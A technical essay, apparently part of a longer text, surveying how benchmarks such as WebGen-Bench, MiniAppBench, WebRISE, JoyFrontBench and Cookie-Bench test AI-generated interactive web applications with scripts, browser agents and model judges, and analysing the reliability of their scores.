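A scripted test can check behavior that a screenshot doesn't show, such as whether a filter button does anything. Someone writes the test before seeing any of the applications, and a program then performs the same actions on each one.

### A longer test for the to-do list

Microsoft's counter test only adds items. Suppose we want to catch the interaction fault in which an item ticked in the Active view stays on the screen. A script could do the following:

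1. Load the page.
2. Type "buy milk" and press Enter, then do the same with "call Anna".
3. Click the button labelled "Active".
4. Tick the checkbox beside "buy milk".
5. Check that "buy milk" has disappeared, that "call Anna" is still there, and that the counter reads "1 item left".

The last step is the assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. A list with the fault fails at this step. The order of the actions matters because the faulty list would pass if the script ticked the item before clicking "Active". A test like this takes few resources to run, usually gives the same result every time, and identifies the fault.

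If a correct list has a button that reads "To do" instead of "Active", the script can't find the button and reports a failure at step 3. This is scored the same as a broken filter, although the script never reached the behavior it was meant to test.

A selector is the rule that a script uses to find an element. Programmers call fixed selectors brittle because of failures like this one. Fixed selectors also favor models that happen to choose the same words as the test's author.

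### Giving the model the tests

WebApp1K, which puts its tests in the prompt, covers 20 kinds of application, such as a blog or an online shop, with 50 problems for each. Every problem is a single user action, such as adding a comment to a blog. Cui used GPT-4o to work out the actions and write two tests for each. In one test, a simulated server accepts the request. In the other, the server returns an error, and in the comment example the application must then show "Failed to add comment" instead of the success message.

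In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems on a single attempt and GPT-4o solved 87.0%. Cui already considered the benchmark saturated for these two models. Extra attempts hardly helped Claude, which solved 88.6% with ten. It failed about 11% of the problems every time, perhaps because those problems are hard or their tests are faulty.

GPT-4o's solution to the comment problem has a text field, a "Submit" button and a place for the message. It passes even though it has no blog post and never displays the comment, because the tests require neither.

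### Twenty tasks in a row

*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead prescribes the technology and tests an application as it grows. It has 50 projects of 20 tasks each, and each project centers on a particular framework or web standard. In one project, a 3D version of the game Snake, early tasks create the floor and the snake, task 9 makes the snake grow when it eats candy, and task 20 lets the player win at a length of 20. Xu and colleagues estimate that a senior engineer needs four to eight hours for a project.

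For each task, the model receives a description and the current files, and returns new or changed files. Playwright then runs the task's tests, an average of 3.6. If a test fails, the model receives the error and gets a second try. If the second try also fails, the whole project ends.

The benchmark's pass@1 score is the share of its 20 tasks that a model completes before its first failed attempt, and pass@2 is the share it completes before failing the same task twice. A model that first fails at task 6, recovers on the retry, and then fails twice at task 16 scores 5/20 (25%) on pass@1 and 15/20 (75%) on pass@2. HumanEval's measures have the same names but score every problem separately.

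Ending at the first failure makes pass@1 drop quickly. If a model has the same probability $p$ of passing each task on the first try, it gets credit for task $i$ only by passing all $i$ tasks up to that point. Its expected score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p^i$$

A model that passes 90% of individual tasks would average about 40%, and one that passes 80% would average about 20%.

The best pass@1 in April 2025 was 25.1%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting the best of five runs. Xu and colleagues compare this with the best SWE-bench Verified score at the time, 65.4%, and treat the lower score as a sign that their benchmark is harder. Much of the difference could come from the stopping rule. The result is also too old to show what current models can do.

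Prescribing a framework makes applications easier to test, but the score then depends partly on how well the model knows that framework. Four projects set the same tasks in React, Vue, Angular and Svelte. With retries, GPT-4o completed 35% of the tasks in React and only 5% in Angular. Xu and colleagues suggest that React's popularity gives models more code to learn from. However, each framework has only one project, so one persistent error can change the result a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25% of the Svelte tasks without extended reasoning and 55% with it.

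### Tests that avoid hidden names

FrontendBench, a 2025 benchmark, pairs each prompt with a test. *WebUIProof* (2026) describes it as 148 such pairs, scored automatically in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. A pair is fair only if the prompt determines everything the test checks.

*JoyFrontBench* (2026) made it an explicit condition that a qualified engineer could derive every scored requirement from the specification, and two reviewers independently checked this. Its 100 specifications, written in Chinese, were developed from interviews with engineers and data analysts at the retailer JD.com and contain 764 tasks with 2,596 criteria.

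*HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HTMLBench-400, a benchmark with 400 requests for single-file pages and 6,000 fixed browser tests. The tests are not allowed to rely on class names, frameworks or a particular DOM layout. Instead, a test might click on visible text, press a key, resize the window or check that the screen has changed.

Leading models fail most of these tests. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, passed 43.7%, GPT-5.4 passed 42.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39.8%. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, passed 35.4%, only about eight points behind Kimi. Wu, Yang and colleagues measured a wider gap on MiniAppBench's 100 public tasks, where a browser agent adapts its actions to each application. Kimi averaged 85.5 there and Qwen averaged 48.2.

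If HTMLBench-400 mainly measured how well the pages work, we would expect a wider gap between these two models. Many of its tests may depend on incidental details, since a test that clicks on visible text works only if the page uses that text. The gap could also be narrow because many of the requirements are too hard for both models. Wu, Yang and colleagues audited the tests for duplicates and superficial checks, but that would not reveal tests that reject correct pages.

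### A scripted interaction in three pictures

Another approach keeps the script but leaves the verdict to a model. *ArtifactsBench* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) has 1,825 tasks, including games, simulations, web applications and vector graphics. It scores each answer in four steps:

1. A program extracts the code from the model's reply and runs it in a browser window of 1024 × 768 pixels.
2. A script interacts with the application and takes one screenshot before the interaction, one during it and one after it.
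3. A multimodal judge, which can read images as well as text, receives the three screenshots, the request, the model's full reply with its code, and a checklist written for the task.
4. The judge rates each of the ten items on the checklist on a 10-point scale. Five concern what the user sees and experiences, such as layout and feedback, and five concern the code, such as its logic and its handling of unexpected input.

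A language model drafted the checklists, and people refined them. No assertion requires a button to read "Active", so the judge can accept a list that says "To do" instead. But the script still has to find something to interact with, and the judge can make mistakes.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 57.0, with an earlier version of the same model as judge. Claude Sonnet 4 followed with 55.8, and GPT-4o scored 38.0. Nearly all models scored lowest on the tasks with the most interaction, but the drop was modest. The top model scored 60.0 on static tasks and 54.9 on the most interactive ones.

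The drop may be small partly because three pictures reveal few interaction faults. Suppose the script adds one item to the to-do list. The pictures might show the empty list, the text typed into the field and the new item in the list. They would look the same whether or not the filters worked. The judge can look for a filter fault in the code, but then it is predicting what the program would do.

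Motion is also hard to judge from still pictures. In the gravity example, the faulty apple falls at a constant speed and the correct one accelerates. Three screenshots show each apple at three heights, and the judge would have to know when each screenshot was taken to tell which apple is accelerating. A stuttering animation or a missing sound would not show up in the screenshots.

### Scripts written for each task

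*RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts that target each task's requirements. In its 300 tasks, a model builds a page from a written request and screenshots of one to five existing pages, borrowing, for example, the layout of one and the colors of another. Requirements such as "clicking 'Details' shows the abstract" specify the control to use and the result to look for. A program uses these requirements to plan up to eight states to reach. It tries up to four possible controls for each state and allows 900 milliseconds for the page to respond, which makes it less brittle than a script with one fixed selector.

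The program also measures the app's behavior in the browser, for example whether a click changed the page's state and whether the layout fits a phone. It tests lists with 300 rows and with none, and inserts an unbroken 80-character string. That string could reveal that long items in the to-do list overlap the counter, which the five-step script above would miss. Fixed rules decide the requirements for which measurements are sufficient, and a multimodal judge rates the rest, about 87% of all requirements.

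Wang and colleagues tested how much of this evidence the judge needs by removing the measurements and the record of actions, leaving only the screenshots. The number of checks on core functions that the evaluation could not settle rose from 26 to 437 out of 918, and the number of individual requirements it could not settle rose from 15 to 1,987 out of 7,608. These screenshots showed several states of each page, so ArtifactsBench's three screenshots are likely to leave at least as much unsettled, although its judge can also read the code.

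GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in October 2026, 52.1 out of 100, although it scored 94.9 for core functions. The overall score for a task is the lowest of three scores: the average over all requirements, core functions, and use of the example pages. A working page that uses the wrong layout therefore gets a low score.

### Trying every control

*I-WebGenBench* uses one program, the Interaction Probe, to test every application instead of a script for each task. Its 201 tasks ask for interactive applications that explain scientific papers. The probe lists the controls on the loaded page and performs a standard action on each: it clicks buttons, types into text fields and moves sliders to their midpoint. After each action, it checks whether the DOM has changed. The controls don't need particular names because the probe recognizes them by type.

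The table shows results for four models. The ranges cover five fields: biology, chemistry, computer science, economics and human–computer interaction. The last column is a separate rating by a multimodal judge, which used screenshots from the probe's run to assess whether the responses made scientific sense.

| Model | Applications that compiled | Interaction rate | Judge's interaction score (out of 40) |
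|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98–100% | 48–66% | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78–97% | 28–48% | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98–100% | 31–52% | 13.9 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 93–100% | 12–19% | 16.3 |

*I-WebGenBench* defines its interaction rate in two ways. The formula gives the share of applications in which at least one action changes the DOM, while a chart of the results gives the share of all controls that respond. The benchmark seems to use the second definition, because it also reports rates for single applications. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's applications compiled, but under that definition only about half of their controls responded.

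Part of this gap may come from the procedure. The main text describes generation in a single pass, but an appendix describes up to five rounds in which a model can use the error message to repair code that doesn't compile. If the main runs included these repairs, models had help with compiling but no similar help with dead controls.

The probe can also count working controls as dead. Suppose a correct to-do list in plain HTML opens empty, with a text field and three filter buttons. Typing in the field doesn't change the DOM until the user presses Enter, and clicking "All" does nothing because that filter is already on. Only "Active" and "Completed" cause a change, by highlighting the chosen button, so the list would have an interaction rate of 50%. The same problem affects a slider that starts at its midpoint and a simulation drawn on a canvas, where the picture can change while the DOM stays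 the same.

Conversely, a DOM change can be the wrong response. If ticking an item changed the counter from "3 items left" to "4 items left", the probe would record a success. The ratings in the table suggest that, in practice, controls can respond without responding correctly. Kimi-K2.5's controls responded more often than Qwen-3.5's in all five fields, but the judge gave Qwen-3.5 the higher score for interaction. Either many of Kimi's responses were not meaningful or the judge misread the screenshots.

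A probe that lists an app's controls at the start would miss any that appear only later. A to-do list that starts empty, for example, has no checkboxes until someone adds an item, so the probe would not test them or find faults in how the list handles completed items.

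## Browser agents that check an application against written requirements

A browser agent, unlike a fixed probe, can add an item to an empty to-do list, find the checkbox that appears, tick it and check the counter. It can also work out that a button labelled "To do" does the same thing as one labelled "Active". The written requirements therefore only have to describe what should happen, and the agent works out how to make it happen on each page.

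### One check at a time

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in its basic form. It has 101 instructions for websites such as blogs, dashboards and online shops. The instructions leave out technical details because a user who can't program would not supply any. Each instruction comes with 4 to 11 test cases, 647 in all, which GPT-4o drafted and two doctoral students corrected.

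A test case consists of an operation and an expected result. For the to-do list, the operation might be "add two items, complete one and show only the active items", and the expected result would be that only the unfinished item is visible. A browser agent called WebVoyager attempts the operation, looks at the screenshots and its own record of actions, and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO. If it runs out of steps, a final prompt makes it choose one of the three. A PARTIAL counts half as much as a YES. If a model gets $Y$ YES answers and $P$ PARTIAL answers on $n$ test cases, its accuracy in percent is

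$$100 \cdot \frac{Y + P/2}{n}$$

DeepSeek-R1 got YES on 24.7% of the test cases and PARTIAL on 6.2%. PARTIAL counts as half, so its score was 27.8%, the best for a general-purpose model in May 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.4% and GPT-4o 12.8%. The generation harness also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 scored 20.8% in Bolt.diy, a tool for building websites, but 14.1% in Aider and 9.0% in OpenHands, which are general coding agents.

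These scores are now out of date. Lu and colleagues raised a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 9.5% to 38.2% by training it on 600 example runs. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) then got much better results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both DeepSeek models with a new harness. The benchmark is still in use, and *WebGen-R1* (2026) compared 15 other models on it.

The differences between kinds of test will probably last longer than the scores themselves. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.3% on tests of design, 29.3% on tests of displayed data and 21.1% on tests of functionality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a wider gap between design and functionality, scoring 52.0% and 17.1%.

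### Three scores and a minimum

MiniAppEval, the judge in MiniAppBench, has more freedom than WebVoyager. Zhang and colleagues give it the user's request, an evaluation reference, the application's full source code, and the application running in a browser. The evaluation reference is a set of notes on what to check for that request. A language model writes it from guidelines by human experts, and nobody edits the result. Because the notes may include requirements that the user didn't state, the judge has instructions to follow the request where the two differ.

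The judge is a language model, Gemini 3 Pro in the published results. It loads the application, looks at its starting state and decides for itself what to click and type. As it goes along, it reads the DOM, the code and the browser's console, where error messages appear. It then gives three scores from 0 to 1, each with a written reason:

- Intention is how well the application serves the purpose of the request.
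- Static is whether the required elements are there and the page is well laid out, before any interaction.
- Dynamic is whether the application behaves correctly over a series of actions, including awkward ones such as submitting an empty task name. One of the examples is the to-do list's interaction fault: add a task, mark it as complete, and check that it leaves the active list.

Zhang and colleagues give the judge no screenshots, to keep the evaluation objective and reproducible. The judge therefore has to infer from the code and the DOM whether a page looks right, and could easily miss a long item that covers the counter.

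An application passes if its lowest score is at least 0.8:

$$\min(S_{\text{Intention}},\, S_{\text{Static}},\, S_{\text{Dynamic}}) \ge 0.8$$

The gravity application with the falling apple scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. It showed the right subject and had a sensible layout, but the judge found the wrong formula in the code, and the apple disappeared after repeated clicks. The average is 0.7, which would count as a near miss. The minimum rule gives the application 0.3, so a good layout can't make up for wrong physics. Zhang and colleagues also tried averages and medians, which agreed less well with human experts.

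The threshold strongly affects the pass rate. GPT-5.2 passes 71.1% of the tasks at a threshold of 0.6, 45.5% at 0.8 and 35.4% at 0.9. However, no model moves by more than two places in the ranking.

In the first results, GPT-5.2 led the 16 models with 45.46%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 41.14%. The mean was 17.05%, and the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, passed 0.66%. By March 2026, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, led the leaderboard kept by Zhang and colleagues with 61.80%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 61.60% and GPT-5.4 with 56.60%. GLM-5's predecessor, GLM-4.7, had scored 18.31%. Much stronger models have come out since, so even these scores are too old to show what current models can do.

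The first results seem to leave out some tasks that the later ones include. The lifestyle category has 32 tasks, but no whole number of passes out of 32 gives GPT-5.2's rate of 82.35%, while 14 out of 17 does. The later models' category rates fit the full set. The overall rise is too large for the missing tasks to explain, but small differences between an early score and a later one mean little.

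Comparisons between subjects are also hard to interpret because the tasks differ in difficulty. The first 16 models passed an average of 33.30% of lifestyle tasks and 11.64% of science tasks, but only 3 of the 32 lifestyle tasks are labeled "hard", compared with 69 of the 187 science tasks.

### What the judge needs in order to be right

Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's inputs one at a time to find out which ones matter, and compared its verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of 200 tasks. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts and the share of applications that each of them passed.

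| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Passed by experts | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.62% | 34% | 33% |
| Without the source code | 70.66% | 33% | 18% |
| Without the browser agent | 66.48% | 34% | 8% |
| Without the evaluation reference | 60.12% | 35% | 67% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, on the assumption that the two labels were swapped. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed. As printed, the figures would mean that the experts passed 8% of the applications in one version and 67% in another, although the sample was the same. With the labels swapped, the experts passed about a third in every version.

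On this reading, the browser agent and the reference prevent different errors. Without the browser agent, the judge rejected nearly all the applications, including most of the good ones. It passed twice as many as it should have when it had no reference, presumably because it lacked information about what could be wrong. The experts failed about two-thirds of the applications, so a judge that failed every one would agree with them about 66% of the time. The judge was no more accurate than that without the browser agent, and less accurate without the reference.

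Zhang and colleagues also checked the full judge on 200 applications from each of three models, with four experts labelling every application. The judge agreed with the experts on 94.5% of GLM-4.7's applications, 90.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 92.3% of GPT-5.2's. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the judge model for its agreement with experts on the same 200 tasks.

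The choice of judge greatly changed the pass rate. On the same GPT-5.2 applications, with the same threshold, the experts passed 43.5%. As judges, Gemini 3 Pro passed 46.0%, GPT-5.2 passed 11.0%, and Qwen3-Coder passed 75.5%. Pass rates on this benchmark are therefore comparable only when the judge is the same. With the judge fixed, the results are stable. Five evaluations of GPT-5.2's applications gave pass rates between 44.5% and 47.5%.

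A judge that knows the request can be too generous. Someone who has just read "draw a seashell" may see a seashell in a shape that others wouldn't recognize. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-step procedure on 55 requests for graphics. One model describes the page without seeing the request, and a second model, which can't see the page, compares the description with the request.

Three models each built the 55 graphics, and people judged 109 of these 165 applications to be bad. The ordinary judge wrongly passed 25 of the bad applications, and the two-step judge wrongly passed only 4. But the two-step judge also passed fewer of the 56 good ones, 34 compared with 48. Overall accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, mainly because most of the applications were bad. The two-step procedure would have lowered accuracy if most had been good. A written description also loses details that the second model may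 need.

### Testing the to-do list as a graph

Separate checks can miss faults in how features work together. *WebRISE* (2026) tries to catch these by turning each task's requirements into a graph of states and transitions, called an Interaction Contract Graph. A small one for the to-do list could look like this:

| Starting state | Goal for the browser agent | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Add "buy milk" and "call Anna" | Two items, All view |
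| Two items, All view | Show only the unfinished items | Two items, Active view |
| Two items, Active view | Complete "buy milk" | One item, Active view |
| One item, Active view | Show all items | Two items, one ticked, All view |

The goals describe what the user wants rather than which element to click, so the same graph works for pages with different designs. Each transition has its own checks. For the third, a DOM check could require the counter to read "1 item left" afterwards, and a visual check could compare screenshots from before and after to confirm that "buy milk" has gone and "call Anna" is still there. A DOM check can also look for a message such as "Saving" that appears and disappears during the action.

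For each transition, the evaluation goes through four steps:

1. It restores the starting state by replaying the actions that reached this state earlier.
2. It takes a screenshot and checks that the conditions for the test hold.
3. The browser agent pursues the goal within a limited number of actions, while a program records changes to the DOM.
4. It takes a second screenshot, and a judge model decides whether each check has passed. An uncertain verdict doesn't count as a pass.

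Replay lets the evaluation test several actions from the same state. After completing "buy milk" in the Active view, it can return to the state with two unfinished items and test deletion from there.

A transition passes only if all its required checks pass. It fails if a check fails, counts as blocked if the agent can't carry out the action, and is skipped if the evaluation can't restore the starting state. Transition validity is the share that pass:

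$$T = \frac{\text{number of transitions passed}}{\text{number of transitions in the graph}} \times 100$$

The second measure, requirement coverage, looks at the requirements behind the transitions. Each requirement $r$ in the set $R$ is linked to one or more checks. If all of them pass, $\text{sat}(r)$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \text{sat}(r) \times 100$$

Suppose a completed item stays on the screen in the Active view. The first two transitions pass and the third fails. The fourth is skipped because the list never reached the state where that transition starts. Transition validity is 2/4, or 50%. Now suppose there are three requirements: adding items (first transition), filtering them (second and fourth), and keeping the filtered view up to date (third). Only the first requirement passes all its checks, so requirement coverage is 33%.

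Both formulas count a skipped transition as a failure, so one early defect can still be counted several times, although *WebRISE* presents the "skipped" label as a way to avoid this. In the example, one fault causes two transitions and two requirements to count as failed. The label does help identify the cause of a low score.

The benchmark has 442 tasks, each in five forms: plain text, text with an outline of the layout, a sketch, a screenshot and a video of the interaction. GPT-5.5 did best of 14 models. It reached 65.6% transition validity and 66.3% requirement coverage when working from videos, and 60.3% and 62.3% when working from plain text.

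Visual quality was a poor predictor of these results. Pages by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, scored 80.8 for visual quality but only 15.5% for transition validity when the model worked from text with a layout outline. When it worked from videos, its visual score fell to 72.8 but its transition validity rose to 49.5%.

*WebRISE* tests whether the graph finds more faults than ordinary test cases by planting 25 faults in pages that had passed all the checks. Each fault affects how the page handles its state. Evaluation with the graph detected 16 of them. Test cases in the style of WebGen-Bench detected 8 if any answer other than YES counted as a detection, and 1 if only NO counted.

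This supports the graph method, but the sample is small and the faults are the kind the graphs are meant to catch. Detection also depends heavily on the defect. In a separate check with 100 pairs of sound and defective pages, the same judge model detected 95 of the defects.

### Many checks passed, few applications finished

A model can pass most checks while finishing few or no applications. Suppose two models each build ten applications with ten requirements each, and both meet 80 of the 100 requirements. If one misses two requirements in every application, it finishes none, while the other could fail two applications completely and finish the remaining eight.

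*GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's technical report on its model, gives both rates for an internal benchmark. A program checks whether each project builds and runs. A judge agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then works through the checklist. For each item, it can read the code, use the page, take screenshots and check the terminal output before marking it pass or fail. A task succeeds only if all its items pass.

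| | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| React projects that build | 100% | 65.0% | 95.0% |
| Vue projects that build | 100% | 70.0% | 100% |
| HTML: items passed | 76.3% | 64.9% | 82.2% |
| HTML: whole tasks passed | 38.9% | 35.4% | 52.2% |
| React: items passed | 71.0% | 49.4% | 70.7% |
| React: whole tasks passed | 34.6% | 17.2% | 39.7% |
| Vue: items passed | 77.1% | 53.8% | 74.3% |
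| Vue: whole tasks passed | 32.7% | 24.5% | 46.9% |

In Vue, GLM-5 passed more checklist items than Claude Opus 4.5 but finished far fewer tasks, so its failures must have been spread over more applications. Based on these figures, someone who wants a usable application immediately would choose Claude, but someone who plans to repair the result might prefer GLM-5. The judge agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 checklist items, and most disagreements were about visual quality.

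More recent models score higher but show the same gap. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 47 game-development tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 93.2% of one set of checks but met all the requirements in only 26 tasks (55.3%).

If every check must pass, a slightly wrong shade of blue counts as much as a button that doesn't work. *JoyFrontBench*, published in November 2026, addresses this with acceptance contracts that specify beforehand which requirements are essential. Each specification has several parts, each with several criteria. A criterion is mandatory if the user can't reach the main goal without it, and a part with mandatory criteria is a core part.

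Let $A_t$ be the share of criteria met in core part $t$. The part is accepted, $P_t = 1$, if $A_t$ is at least 0.8 and all its mandatory criteria are met. Otherwise $P_t = 0$. The application succeeds if

$$S = B \times \prod_{t} P_t = 1$$

where $B$ is 1 if the application builds and runs, and 0 if it doesn't. A single rejected core part makes the product zero. JoyFrontBench also reports an average score, which gives partial credit for every part.

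One of the test applications was a dashboard for personal finances. When a user entered a transfer of −5 dollars, it silently dropped the minus sign and asked them to confirm a transfer of 5 dollars. It also failed to update the budget view after a valid transfer. Five of the seven parts scored 100% and two scored 66.67%, so the average was 90.48%. The application still failed, because the two faults broke mandatory criteria in two core parts, and failure seems a better verdict than a high average for a program that handles money.

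The 80% rule is harder to defend because most core parts have so few criteria that reaching 80% means meeting all of them. An animation of an octopus playing the drums met all its mandatory criteria but failed because the octopus's arms didn't taper and the drums didn't move when struck. On the benchmark's 30 public specifications, lowering the threshold from 80% to 75% raised the mean success rate from 50.89% to 58.22%.

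On the 70 test specifications, the average score across five recent models was 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their applications succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 90.53%, but came third in successful applications with 55.71%. Qwen3.8 Max came first with 57.62%. Differences this small are not reliable, since results varied a lot between repeated runs. Each model attempted every specification three times, and the average model had both successes and failures on 48.6% of the specifications.

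The models' ranking also changed with the harness. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 40.00% of its runs with the OpenHands harness, the lowest rate of the five models, but in 49.05% with OpenCode, the second-highest rate.

### When a failed check is the agent's fault

All these scores depend on the agent using the application competently. If the agent overlooks the filter, a correct to-do list fails. WebGen-Bench forces a verdict when the agent runs out of steps, so a slow agent can answer NO before finishing the test. The "blocked" label in WebRISE usually means a control is missing or broken, but it also covers cases where the agent can't work out how to use a control, and the application gets no credit.

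Lu and colleagues had people repeat the tests on websites generated by three models. The agent's verdicts matched the human verdicts in 86.1% to 94.4% of the test cases.

| Model | Accuracy according to the agent | Accuracy according to people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.8% | 30.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 21.3% |

The agent scored DeepSeek-R1 somewhat too low, but the other two scores were almost right and the ranking was the same. Wrong passes and wrong failures largely cancel out in an average.

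A judge's errors don't cancel out when a single failure rejects the whole application. The finance dashboard had eight mandatory criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an application meets, and does so at random, a perfect dashboard would pass only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Judge errors could therefore account for part of the gap between passed checks and finished applications.

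JoyFrontBench's judge agreed with people on 83.47% of 726 criteria. It was slightly too generous on average, so many of its errors must have been wrong passes, which raise the success rate. *JoyFrontBench* has no human check of the judge's verdicts on whole applications, so the net effect of these errors on the success rate is unknown.

As a precaution, some benchmarks test the agent on a page known to work. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* keeps only pages on which its agent completed the whole recorded sequence of actions, and WebRISE keeps a task only if the evaluation runs reliably on a correct example page. This rules out actions that the agent can never perform. But a generated page may have quite different controls from the example, and the filtering may remove the interactions that are hardest to test.

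Access to the code also helps. An agent that can't find the filter on the page can search for it in the source, which may be why MiniAppEval rejected many more good applications when it had no code. JoyFrontBench adds a program that checks whether each verdict has the right kind of evidence. If it doesn't, the judge has to gather more. The program can't check whether the judge interpreted the evidence correctly.

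The agent can also make a broken application look as if it works. MiniAppEval clicks by running JavaScript inside the page. Such a click can trigger a button covered by another element, which a person with a mouse couldn't reach. The application would get credit for a feature that its users can't use.

### Behavior that is not on the list

A better agent doesn't help with faults that no test case covers. For WebGen-Bench, Lu and colleagues aimed to write at least one test case for every requirement in an instruction, but *WebUIProof* puts that benchmark's coverage at 49.24% and its own at 97.23%. The figures measure the share of required page elements that appear in a test, which is a stricter standard than one test per requirement. This standard also favors WebUIProof, which added tests for elements that had none.

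Even full coverage of the elements would leave a lot untested. A test of the to-do list could click all three filters and tick every item without ever ticking an item in the Active view. With three items, the list has 24 states. Switching filters and ticking or unticking the visible items gives 96 transitions, before anyone adds, edits or deletes anything. WebRISE tests an average of 12.4 transitions per task. Most of the 96 would behave alike, so there is no need to test them all, but building the graph means guessing which ones might behave differently.

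MiniAppEval depends less on its list because the judge can investigate anything that looks wrong. But it did worst without an evaluation reference, so in practice it still depends on someone anticipating what could go wrong.

A benchmark can also include requirements that users would expect but didn't mention. For example, a list should return to its first page when the user changes the filter. More than half of the 5,271 requirements in WebRISE are unstated in this way. When given plain-text prompts, models met an average of 56.4% of the stated requirements and 43.0% of the unstated ones. Some of the unstated requirements may be matters of taste. The people who supplied the tasks came mainly from one region, and WebRISE acknowledges that local habits influenced what counts as expected behavior. JoyFrontBench scores only what an engineer could derive from the specification, which is fairer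 to the model but leaves more faults unscored.

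## Exploring the application first and scoring it afterwards

An agent with a checklist can easily miss faults that no item on the list covers, such as a completed task that stays in the Active view. Two benchmarks therefore have an agent use the application without a checklist and record what happens, and a judge then scores the record.

Yang and colleagues designed Cookie, the evaluator for Cookie-Bench, to explore an application before scoring it, because a judge that commits to a score early tends to interpret later events to fit that score. Liu and colleagues took this approach in WebCraftBench because an agent that works through fixed targets leaves all other behavior unassessed. According to its prompts, *LiveEvalBench* (2026) instead gives the testing agent the scoring rubric from the start and has the same agent submit the verdict.

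Separating exploration from scoring also allows a different model to do each. When *WebViSE* (2026), a study of website generation, ran Cookie-Bench, ByteDance's Seed2.0 Lite explored the applications and GPT-5 scored them.

One disadvantage is that the explorer may never reach a feature that the user asked for, which leaves the judge with no evidence about it. Cookie doesn't treat an untested feature as broken unless the code shows a problem, whereas WebCraftBench counts a requirement as unmet unless the record shows that the running application meets it. A working filter that the agent never clicked would therefore lower the score in WebCraftBench but not in Cookie.

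### Cookie's three stages

1. **Static impression.** Cookie opens the page without touching it. A model that can read images receives a screenshot, the source code, the request and any error messages, and gives provisional scores from 0 to 8 for functionality and aesthetics.
2. **Free interaction.** A browser agent explores the application within a step limit. Its instructions are to use the application and document what happens, not to score it. Cookie records video, sound, a screenshot at each step and a log of the actions.
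3. **Delayed scoring.** A judge looks through the recording for problems that the first stage missed and then adjusts the provisional scores. A critical problem costs at least 2 points, a major one 1 point and a minor one half a point.

Video can show faults in motion that are hard to see in a few screenshots, such as the apple that falls at a constant speed. Cookie also pauses the application while the agent selects its next action, because otherwise an enemy in a game could reach the player during that time.

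Yang and colleagues describe Cookie as free of references and checklists. Nobody writes requirements for each task, but the judge follows a long set of fixed rules, such as deducting a point for text with poor contrast and at least two for an interface in the wrong language. While exploring, the agent doesn't try unusual inputs, and in real-time games it checks only the basic controls, so a fault on a game's second level would probably go unnoticed.

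### A jump that was too short

Given only the request "Super Mario", Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a complete platform game in a single HTML file, with enemies, coins, power-ups and sound. The first stage gave it the full 8 points for functionality because the code contained everything such a game needs.

The agent then played for 27 steps. It started the game, walked right, jumped twice and stopped at the edge of the first gap. After watching the video, the judge reported that the jump was too short to clear the gap and lowered the score to 7.

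Yang and colleagues present this as a fault that only playing the game can reveal. Such faults exist, since the jump height, walking speed and gap width can each look reasonable in the code and still make the gap impossible to cross. However, the log doesn't show that this game had one. The agent pressed the jump key only at steps 5 and 8, once to try the control and once to get past an enemy. In the last four steps it pressed only the right arrow, each time noting that it would jump next. It also pressed one key at a time, but crossing a gap in a platform game usually requires holding a direction key during the jump.

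The judge nevertheless wrote that the agent had tried to cross several times and failed. It may have mistaken the agent's poor play for a fault in the game. The final score is also hard to justify. If nobody could cross the first gap, Cookie's rules would call for a deduction of about 3 points for an unplayable game, and if players could cross it, there was no reason to deduct anything.

### How often Cookie agrees with people

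To validate Cookie, Yang and colleagues had people judge 528 applications, one from each of four models for each of 132 requests. For each request, people ranked the four applications overall. They also rated functionality and aesthetics separately, using a rubric of pass-or-fail items. The four applications form six pairs, and Cookie agrees with people on a pair if both prefer the same application or both call it a tie.

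| Version of Cookie | Overall | Functionality | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.6% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| Source code only | 53.8% | 29.5% | 52.0% |
| Source code and one screenshot | 56.7% | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Interaction without the static impression | 57.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Scores given during the interaction | 40.6% | 35.2% | 28.0% |

Delaying the scores makes the largest difference, 21 percentage points overall. But the version that scores at every step reaches only 40.6%, less than random guessing would achieve on pairs without ties, so it may have a more specific defect, such as producing many ties where people had a preference. If so, the comparison overstates how much a delay would help a better-designed evaluator.

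The functionality column is better evidence that using the application helps. Agreement there rises from 32.1% with the code and a screenshot to 52.9% with the full procedure. The overall gain is smaller because reading the code alone already gives 53.8% agreement.

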